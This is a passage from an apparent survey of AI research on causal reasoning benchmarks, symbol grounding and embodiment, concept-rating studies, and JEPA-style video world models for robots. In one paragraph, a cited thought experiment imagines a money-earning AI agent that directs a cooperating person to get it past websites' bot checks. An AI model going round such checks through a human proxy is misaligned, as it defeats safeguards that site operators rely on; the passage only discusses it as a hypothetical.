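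These scores measure whether an answer spells out its causal story, not whether the story is true, as Wang and colleagues make clear. An essay could score well on links by stating every step of a false causal chain, while a sound but terse essay could score badly. The automatic grader agreed fairly closely with human judges (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between the humans themselves), but a score of 65 out of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing what a well-read person would score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are also no longer their makers' latest models.

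### Agents that run the experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far to the one Pearl proposed. In its harder half, the output of a greenhouse, a data centre or some other system has dropped, and an agent has to find out why and recommend a fix. The agent can choose among about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. It gets 15 experiments, each of which either records 400 units as they are running or sets some controls on 400 fresh ones, and it can write code to analyse the results. A hidden causal model generates all the data. The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so what the agent learned about real greenhouses in training does not reveal which control matters.

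Chen and colleagues grade a fix by simulating it. If U is the average true output, a recommendation a scores

B(a) = (U(a) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

with negative values counted as zero, and it passes at 0.9 or more. If output has fallen to 60 and the best possible fix restores it to 100, a fix that reaches 94 scores 34/40 = 0.85 and fails. To have a world accepted, the agent must also give a mostly correct account of the cause, including which signals were decoys.

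GPT-6 Astra was accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The share of worlds in which the fix worked, whatever the explanation, depended heavily on what was wrong:

| What the agent had to discover | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes only the reported output, not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
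| The right dose is in the middle of the range | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| The control must move the opposite way to what the correlation suggests | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes each need a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The GPT-6 figures come from six worlds of each kind with three runs apiece, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

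Because every experiment runs on a known model, Chen and colleagues could see where investigations went wrong. The GPT-6 agents tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half their runs tried a combination and dose that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped sooner and tested the controls in the helpful direction in only 44% of runs. Agents that found a working fix nearly always recommended it, but across all the models only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation.

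A crude scripted procedure repaired 51% of the worlds, about as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. Choosing controls at random repaired 13%. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests them, and recommends what works. It came this close partly because it kept all its data, while an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. The script could not explain the mechanism well, and, like the agents, it failed on worlds with two separate causes or a subgroup.

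Models did much better on the easier half of ACED, where the question already specifies what to find out. On plain questions about effects and probabilities, nine of the 17 models tested reached at least 96% with at least one agent design. On harder causal questions and decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra did worse than both, partly because the task allows only four turns.

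Pearl was therefore too pessimistic, since agents given raw data and a limited number of experiments can find causes they could not have learned from any article, though they are not yet good at it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Google has released Gemini 4, and ACED did not include Claude Fable 5.2, so the 43% may already understate the best current systems. On combinations, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 61%, which suggests that such gaps can close quickly.

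### Training on simulated causes

Reward training needs known correct answers, which counterfactual questions lack in real life. For example, nobody can observe how large a tumour would have grown if the patient had taken a different drug. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model write Python programs that simulate small causal worlds. Running a program gives the answer to any question about its world.

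A toy version has three variables with meaningless names, as theirs do:

zarn = u₁, pelk = zarn + u₂, mosk = 2 × pelk − zarn + u₃

Suppose zarn is 1, pelk is 3 and mosk is 6. What would mosk have been if zarn had been 4? The observations imply that u₁ = 1, u₂ = 2 and u₃ = 1. Setting zarn to 4 and keeping u₂ and u₃ gives pelk = 6 and mosk = 12 − 4 + 1 = 9. The model earns its reward only if it gets every variable right, not just the one asked about, so lucky guesses are rare. With ten yes-or-no variables, random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

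Language models tend to write broken code when asked for a large world all at once, so Astorga and colleagues add one variable at a time and check the program at every step. The same approach helps translate existing knowledge into code. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, correctly converted a clinical scale for stroke severity in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it converted the whole scale at once. Astorga and colleagues also turn programs into ordinary prose, so that the model can practise on text while the program still supplies the answer.

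Training on programs with meaningless variables improved models' performance on unseen medical questions, questions in prose, and tests built by other researchers. More data helped, as did moving gradually to larger worlds. A model could also improve by practising on worlds it had written itself. The trained models beat larger models from the same family that had not had this training.

This is fairly direct evidence against Pearl's 2023 claim that such a system would have to start again with each new problem of the same structure. A model that gets better at medicine by practising on zarn and pelk has learned something about structure. But this skill is narrower than the one ACED tests, because every question in CauSim fully describes the causal model, and the model being trained only has to work out the consequences.

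### Finding the variables in raw data

Benchmarks and simulators give the system a list of named variables, but a household robot gets pixels. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues proposed that networks should learn both the variables and the causal relations between them from such low-level data. They expect this to help with distribution shift because changes in the world tend to affect only a few causal variables. For example, switching on a kitchen light changes nearly every pixel but only one causal variable, so a system that had found the right variables would need to update very little.

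The formal version assumes that hidden variables z obey a causal model and produce the observations through an unknown function, x = g(z). The aim is to recover z from x. At best, this can be done up to order and scale, since it can't be learned from images that the first variable is called "tap" or that it is in litres per minute. Even this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that the brightness of the light, b, and the flow from the tap, t, vary independently, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (b + t)/√2 and (b − t)/√2 are also independent, with the same distribution. A network that described the kitchen in terms of these two mixtures could reproduce every image exactly as often as it occurs, so the mistake could not be detected from any number of images.

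Interventions can show which description is correct. If someone raises the variance of the tap flow to 4 and leaves the light alone, only t changes in the correct description. In the mixed-up one, both variables now have a variance of 2.5 and have become correlated. A learner who knows that each experiment affects a single variable can therefore reject the mixtures.

Researchers have worked out how many such experiments are enough. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2023), Squires and colleagues proved that when all the relationships are linear, one intervention per hidden variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, without assuming linearity, two different interventions on each variable are enough, provided that each cuts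 the variable off from its usual causes. For a kitchen with 50 relevant variables, 100 experiments would be enough if each acted on only one variable. A robot's ordinary actions affect several variables at once. Mopping, for example, moves the water, the mop and perhaps the extension lead.

Most demonstrations have used synthetic data or simulated scenes with a handful of variables. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested methods on a real system that was deliberately easy. It was an optical device that satisfied the theory's core assumptions, and they controlled the true causes, such as the colour of a light source and the angles of polarising filters. All the methods failed to recover the causes. Most also failed on a simplified synthetic version, so the messiness of real images can't be the whole explanation.

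### Trained skill or built-in structure

On present evidence, models have gained far more causal skill from examples and reward than from causal structure designed into the network. Trained models answer well-posed causal questions about unfamiliar worlds, and the best of them repair about half the broken systems in ACED, while causal representation learning has not yet recovered the few variables that control an optical bench. Training also fits Sutton's bitter lesson, because programs like those in CauSim can supply almost unlimited practice.

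Methods designed to find causal variables offer a proof, which training does not, that they find the right variables if their assumptions hold. A robot could then rely on those variables after a change in conditions it had never encountered. But nobody can check the assumptions without already knowing a good deal about the variables. The comparison of learned world models with and without a correct causal graph suggests that causal structure supplied by people is more useful, but someone has to draw the graph.

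Pearl proposes combining a language model with his calculus of interventions and counterfactuals, and ACED offers some support for this. On the harder well-posed questions, a classical procedure that chooses its experiments to suit the question scored 96%, slightly above the best language-model agent's 94%. An agent that can write code could call such a procedure, much as provers call Lean. But someone still has to name the variables and pose the question. In the repair task, the agents had to work out for themselves what to test, and most of them went wrong at that step.

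## Whether understanding requires a body

A network trained only on images of a kitchen can't learn that one of the objects in them is called a tap. A language model trained only on text has the opposite problem, because its training includes thousands of sentences about taps but no contact with an actual tap. Some researchers conclude that such a model doesn't understand what it writes, and some of them also think that general AI will therefore need a body.

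### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who read its output. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more entries. An adult might manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Somebody learning Chinese this way as a first language would never find out what the words mean. Harnad thought symbolic AI programs were in this second position because their rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols.

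The standard reply was to connect the program to the world, for example by attaching a camera. Harnad answered that picking out what symbols refer to is most of the problem, and he sketched a solution in three stages. First, the system stores copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which let it judge how alike two horses look. Next, it learns which features distinguish horses from donkeys and attaches the name "horse" to horses, which he thought neural networks could do. Finally, it combines names into descriptions. If it can already recognise horses and stripes, the description "a horse with stripes" lets it recognise the first zebra it sees.

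On Harnad's account, a system needs contact with the world only to learn a basic vocabulary and can learn the rest from words. Language models lack even that contact, but Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI. A language model represents "horse" as a long list of numbers, adjusted during training to fit how people write about horses. Mollo and Millière argue that such internal states can refer to real things even if the model has only seen text.

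Harnad disagrees in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. He also separates Turing's original test, in which a machine must converse like a person, from a harder one in which a robot must also act like a person towards the things it talks about. In his view, language models do so well at the first test without direct grounding partly because human language, at a large enough scale, has constraints of its own that keep their output coherent.

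### Office robots and babies

Brooks approached embodiment through engineering. AI researchers usually divided intelligence into parts, such as perception, knowledge and planning, that passed representations to one another. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) argued that nobody understood human-level intelligence well enough to divide it correctly. Brooks instead built complete but simple robots out of layers that each linked sensing directly to action. One layer might steer away from obstacles while another made the robot wander. These robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

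As Jordanous (2020) recounts in a retrospective, Brooks reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, and comparatively little time to get from them to language and mathematics. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could perceive and act. AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order and is now much better at mathematics than at housework, so engineers don't have to follow evolution's sequence. But these systems learned from text written by people with bodies, a shortcut that evolution didn't have.

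The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser made the developmental case for embodiment in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), which draws six lessons from babies. When nine-month-olds see a toy through the wall of a clear box, they tend to reach straight for it and hit the wall, even though the box has an opening. In one experiment, babies took clear containers home to play with at eight months. A month later they quickly found the opening, while babies who had played with opaque containers did not. They had learned about transparency without instruction, by touching surfaces they had not seen.

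This is good evidence that acting on objects teaches babies something they don't readily pick up by looking. It doesn't show that acting is the only way to learn it, and an adult could explain transparency to another adult in one sentence.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that no system without a body can have general intelligence, however much it learns. The weak claim is that a body makes learning faster or concepts richer. The evidence from babies supports the weak claim, but people often cite such evidence for the strong one.

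Tan and Jaiswal (2023) defend the strong claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They argue that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, since a system planning a route must know which routes are feasible, given things like overhead clearance and how much weight a floor can bear. They add that language is only an interpretation of reality. For example, the explanation of why a banana is safe to eat eventually comes down to other people having eaten bananas of that shade. They expect most careful AI researchers not to call a system general AI until it has successfully run a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time.

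The first argument shows that a planner needs facts about the physical world, but it can get them without a body, for example by reading the height of a doorway in a building plan. The second is right that somebody had to eat the banana, but it need not have been the planner. Most people know which mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them. The third is about what would persuade researchers, and a system could have an ability before anyone was persuaded. Tan and Jaiswal's claim is weaker than its wording suggests, because their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so a character in a realistic video game could satisfy it.

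### A thinker with no senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that thinking doesn't require senses. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. This description doesn't seem contradictory, so Chalmers considers such a being possible unless some fact about the nature of thought rules it out.

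Chalmers then goes through the theories that might supply such a fact. They hold that all concepts are partly sensory, that all thinking involves the body, or that all thoughts depend on links to the thinker's surroundings. In each case he finds it plausible that some thoughts are like this and much less plausible that all are. The concept "red" may well have a sensory ingredient, but the concept "two" probably doesn't. He adds that even if real thinking has a hidden essence that ties it to the senses, a machine that met every other condition for thinking would be on a par with human thinkers, which is enough for the question of what AI systems can do.

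A pure thinker, which has no senses, could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could form ideas about causes, laws and objects, but it could not think about a particular person such as Barack Obama. Language largely removes this last limit, because a chain of speakers connects the word "Obama" to the man himself. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not prove that language models don't think, though he does not claim that they do.

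Chalmers also doubts that senses improve performance on written tasks. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without image input on law exams and similar tests, and their scores were usually equal or close. He argues that a powerful text model should do about as well as a model that receives images, if it gets all the same information in words. That condition is hard to meet because text leaves out things like the pressure of a hand on a mop, so on this argument a body could still help by collecting that information.

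### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between the two camps. They define grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to things outside the symbol system, and embodiment as presence in physical space. An agent that works on files and websites can therefore be grounded without being embodied. They treat intelligence as a set of four properties and ask whether each one needs grounding and whether it needs a body.

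| Property | Needs grounding? | Possible without a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another | Yes, since survival is only one difficult goal among many |
| Prediction | No, because language models predict text from its statistics | Yes |
| Understanding of causes | Yes, because an agent has to act and observe what changes | Yes, in any digital environment with consistent rules |
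| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent needs feedback on which outcomes are good | Yes, as programs that learned Go by playing themselves did |

The weakest step is the inference from this table that intelligence requires grounding. Ma and Narayanan take five published definitions of intelligence and argue that an agent with all four properties would satisfy all five. That makes the properties sufficient for intelligence, but their conclusion follows only if the properties are also necessary. A car, fuel and a driving licence are enough to get someone to work, and all three cost money, but getting to work doesn't require money, because some people can walk.

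They try to close the gap by saying that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. But prediction can achieve more than they allow. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested had learned only to predict text, and they still solved hard mathematics problems when they had enough attempts. The requirement that an agent must act to understand causes is also too strict, since a model can learn about causes from reports of other people's experiments. And Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a chatbot's answers as grounding. By that standard nearly every current chatbot has some grounding, so requiring it excludes few of the systems that critics had in mind.

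Their case against the need for a body is better, because it only requires that the four properties are sufficient and that one bodiless system could have them all. Their evidence comes from separate, narrow programs, so they use a thought experiment to argue that one system could combine the properties. They imagine a language model with tools and a memory that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes and data processing, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money and gets the model past websites' bot checks, but only on its instructions. The model therefore has occasional use of another person's body.

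One objection is that such an agent would lack physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan reply that it wouldn't need any, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. But the first of their five definitions of intelligence measures success "in a wide range of environments", and the physical world is an important one. They also concede that AI will probably first become intelligent through embodiment, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. So they reject the strong claim but accept most of the weak one.

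### What models know about smell and touch

These arguments rarely cite measurements, but psychologists can test how closely a model's concepts resemble people's. They ask large groups of people to rate words, for instance on how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and ask a model the same questions.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven scales covered features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Six covered the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and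 GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

Two people don't give identical ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of individuals as the benchmark. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Each case is one model on one scale, so four models give 28 cases on seven scales, 24 on six and 20 on five.

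| Type of scale | Cases in which a model matched the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (pleasantness, excitement, size and others) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Motor | 2 of 20 (10%) |

GPT-4 was the only model to match people on any of the sensory and motor scales, with six matches, and it also matched them on all seven of the other scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

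GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by measuring how strongly each scale correlated with vision in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. Scales that correlated more strongly with vision improved more from the text-only model to the one trained on images, and touch was among those that gained. The strength of the correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models.

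This fits the idea that training on images helps a model with related senses, but the comparison is not controlled, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much besides images and little is public about how either was trained. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that images were not the only way to improve. In the commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) nevertheless welcome language models as a tool for separating what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

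A later experiment closed much of the gap without giving a model any senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of words, then tested it on other words. They measured how closely the similarities between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's ratings, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words. Dutch training on sensory ratings alone also somewhat improved the ratings for movement.

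However, training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format improved the ratings very little. The model may have learned mainly how to turn what it already knew into ratings, so the original gap may have been partly in how it reported its knowledge. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the experiment shows that a model can learn some of the results of bodily experience from them, not that the experience is irrelevant.

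Newer models still differ from people when they have to say what a word brings to mind instead of rating it on given features. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model was given 293 abstract nouns and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind, as psychologists had previously asked people. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better.

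When the same models rated words directly on 14 scales, the best reached 0.76 against about 0.87 for people, and larger models did do better. So the models hold a good deal of information about which concepts involve emotion or the senses, but they don't use it the way people do when listing associations freely. Part of the 0.97 comes from averaging over many people, and one person asked ten times, as each model was, would probably fall well short of it too. Xu and colleagues' benchmark of one person against another is fairer. The instruction training that turns a model into an assistant also seems to widen the gap, because versions without it were moderately closer to people, though they had the same overall pattern.

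### From concepts to problem-solving

These studies show how closely a model's reports about concepts resemble people's, and grounding theorists would expect a body to affect that resemblance. They don't show whether the differences make a model worse at solving problems. A model might underrate how much mopping uses the torso and still sensibly advise starting at the far wall and working towards the door. The error would matter more if the model had to move the arm holding the mop, but a rating task can't test that.

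People who lack a sense also show how much can be learned through language. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born blind represented colours much as sighted people do. Blind people have other senses, though, and Chalmers thinks that a human born with none would probably never learn to think. But this may reflect how human brains develop and have no bearing on machines.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence about problem-solving. Language models have no bodies, yet OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These results refute the strong claim that real reasoning needs a body. They are much weaker evidence about physical tasks such as cooking, because mathematics is where the senses seem to matter least, which is why Chalmers gave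 his pure thinker arithmetic first. If general AI has to do housework, it needs a body by definition, and the remaining question is how it can best learn to do it.

Language models need far more text than people do. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read. But this doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having a body, because children also start with an evolved brain and have adults who respond to them.

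A better test compares similar models with and without sensory training. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that if such models have the same internal representations of certain concepts, there is little reason to think grounding matters for those concepts. Chalmers reports that studies by Pavlick and others found text-trained models arranging colours and spatial directions almost as models with visual training do. But colours and directions are easy to put into words. A difference is more likely to appear in things people seldom describe, such as how wet tile feels just before a foot slips.

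## World models learned from video

Video shows many things that people seldom put into words, such as how a mop drags on wet tile. LeCun has long argued that machines should learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching it. In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed agents that would use a world model to predict the results of an action before taking it. In late 2025 he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris to pursue the idea, with about a billion dollars from investors.

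### Too little in text, too much in pixels

At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that young children learn more about the world by looking at it than the largest chatbot learns from everything written on the internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry one to two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 60 to 115 trillion bytes of visual data, compared with 40 trillion bytes in ten trillion tokens of text at four bytes each.

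Bytes are a crude measure, though, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and LeCun himself thinks most of the detail in them isn't worth predicting. Video also leaves out force, as text does.

LeCun thinks that the training method behind language models doesn't carry over to video, for reasons discussed in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can usefully do the same for every possible next video frame. Suppose a glass breaks on the kitchen floor and one shard is equally likely to slide left or right. A model that must output a single picture, and is trained to minimize squared error at each pixel, does best by drawing a half-transparent shard in both places, which can't happen. LeCun would rather have the model predict an abstract description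 in which both outcomes count as "broken glass on the floor". He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure while ignoring where each molecule is.

Modern video generators sample one possible future instead of averaging the possibilities, so they avoid the half-transparent shard, and this part of the argument is now weaker. The complaint about wasted effort still applies, because a robot that only needs to fetch a broom doesn't need to know the exact position of every shard. In September 2026 LeCun was still calling pixel prediction a false problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

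### Predicting encodings

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns patches of a video clip into lists of numbers called embeddings. During training, some patches are hidden. The encoder processes the rest, and a second network, the predictor, guesses the embeddings of the hidden patches. If a hidden patch contains a mop head, the predictor has to predict something like "mop head, moving left" but not the position of each strand.

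Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from LeCun's former group at Meta, minimise the loss

‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, Δ marks where the missing patches belong, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, counted only over the missing patches.

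The network can minimize this loss without learning anything. If the encoder gives every input the same encoding, say all zeros, the predictor can output zeros and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and sg and θ̄ are meant to discourage it. The "stop-gradient" sg makes training treat the target as fixed, so each update can improve the prediction but can't move the target closer to it. The target comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights θ̄ are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's weights θ. Collapse is still possible, since it would still give zero loss, but training no longer pushes directly towards it.

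The other standard remedy, according to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), is a penalty called variance-covariance regularisation (VCReg). The penalty grows when any number in the encoding barely varies across inputs, or when two of the numbers carry the same information. A collapsed encoder's output doesn't vary at all, so its penalty is large. The loss is then the prediction error plus λ times the penalty on the encodings, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Juno* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a loss of the same form.

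Assran and colleagues trained encoders with up to a billion weights on 22 million videos, totaling more than a million hours. They then froze the largest encoder and tested how well a small added network could perform tasks using its encodings. In one test, the system watches someone cooking and must predict the next action a second before it starts, choosing from 3,568 possibilities. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which had eight billion weights. With a smaller encoder, increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point.

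### Planning towards a picture

Training on video alone leaves the model at Pearl's level of seeing. It can predict what usually happens next in a kitchen, but not what would happen if the robot moved its arm, because the videos don't come with a record of anyone's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. Along with each frame, this predictor receives the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand and how these change next, and it predicts the encoding of the following frame. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

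LeCun's favourite example of early learning also involves acting as well as watching. He describes babies of about eight months who experiment by throwing toys from a high chair and watching them fall. The 62 hours of robot data play a similar role for V-JEPA 2-AC, and it is striking that so few hours were enough.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The system encodes this picture as z_g and the current camera image as z, and looks for the sequence of actions a₁ to a_T that minimises

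‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the current state of the hand. The predictor never touches the robot during this search. It only imagines the outcome of each candidate sequence, and the planner keeps the one that ends nearest the goal.

The search uses the cross-entropy method. Suppose the hand needs to move 8 cm to the right. The planner first draws hundreds of random moves centred on no movement, and the predicted outcomes closest to the picture come from moves of 5 to 11 cm to the right. The next batch centres on those moves, with less spread, and after ten rounds the moves cluster around 8 cm. The robot makes the first move, looks again and repeats the whole search.

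Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy (a network that maps what a robot sees directly to an action). Each number below is based on 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
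| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the first task includes the second. Small samples may explain the difference, but so may the two intermediate pictures that the researchers supplied for picking and placing, in addition to the final one. These showed the object in the gripper and the object near its destination. In the timed trials, the planner considered only one move ahead, and a move covers at most about 13 cm. Given only a picture of the cup in its new place, it might have moved the gripper towards that place without picking up the cup.

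The group also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, because each builds on the errors of the last, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In a comparison at one laboratory, the group's model took 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes and never managed to pick up and place either object. This is good evidence that planning by generating video is slow, but weaker evidence that predicting images is the wrong approach, because Cosmos got a tenth as many samples per round and, as far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

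### More robots and a scaling law

A larger model from Meta in October 2026 was designed to address two of these weaknesses, the short horizon and the intermediate pictures. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used a frozen encoder from the newer V-JEPA 2.1 and scaled up only the predictor, from 22 million to 8 billion weights. They trained it on 23 public collections covering 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded actions.

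The prediction error fell with the training computation C according to

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is a floor that no amount of computation removes. An ordinary power law has a constant exponent, but here the exponent itself changes with C. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion weights, and it predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models better than an ordinary power law did. On their figures for a real robot arm, the error falls from roughly 0.26 at 10²¹ arithmetic operations to 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³, with the floor at 0.218. So the largest models have almost used up what this recipe can get from this data, and Zholus and colleagues expect further gains to need more varied robot data.

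In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a fairly regular order. The models learned to steer the hand at about 10²⁰ operations, to move while holding an object at about 3 × 10²⁰, to get round an obstacle between 10²¹ and 10²², and to push an object towards a target at 10²². When the predictor was trained to run only two steps ahead on its own output, larger models were not reliably better at getting round the obstacle. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps, success rose steadily with scale.

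On the real arm, the planner got one image of the final state and no intermediate images. Zholus and colleagues also ran two policies from the π family, which take instructions in words.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

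The comparison is loose because a picture and a sentence are different kinds of instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies failed at lifting because their robot training data rarely used the word "lift". The 27% that Zholus and colleagues report also can't be compared directly with V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65%, because V-JEPA 2-AC was given intermediate pictures. Planning to a distant goal from one picture works, but not yet well enough to leave a robot unsupervised.

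### Generating the future as images

Most of the money and effort in the field goes into models that produce pictures. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a survey of the race to build world models, describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which turns a request for, say, a snowy mountain at dusk into a scene that a user can explore for several minutes and change, for example by making it rain. 蒋 classes Genie 3 as a video-game simulator, but one in which an agent can act, see what happens and learn.

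World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, builds models of this kind. Its product Marble generates three-dimensional scenes. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), its newer model, announced in September, works with text, images, video and 3D, generates up to a minute of video with exact control of the camera, and reconstructs real places from a few photographs more accurately than specialised systems. World Labs has since released Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. The results World Labs gives are mostly about appearance, though, and a scene can look right from every angle but be no use for predicting what happens when something in it is pushed.

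Dreamer 4, which DeepMind presented in September 2025, is better evidence that generating images can support planning. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then practised by trying out actions in that model and learning from the imagined results. It managed to mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions, in a landscape that is new each game. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, thinks the core problem of robotics is solved in principle and that data, computation and deployment remain. But data may be the hard part. Minecraft has fixed rules and plenty of recorded play, and the RoboJEPA curve is already close to its floor after nearly 7,000 hours of robot actions.

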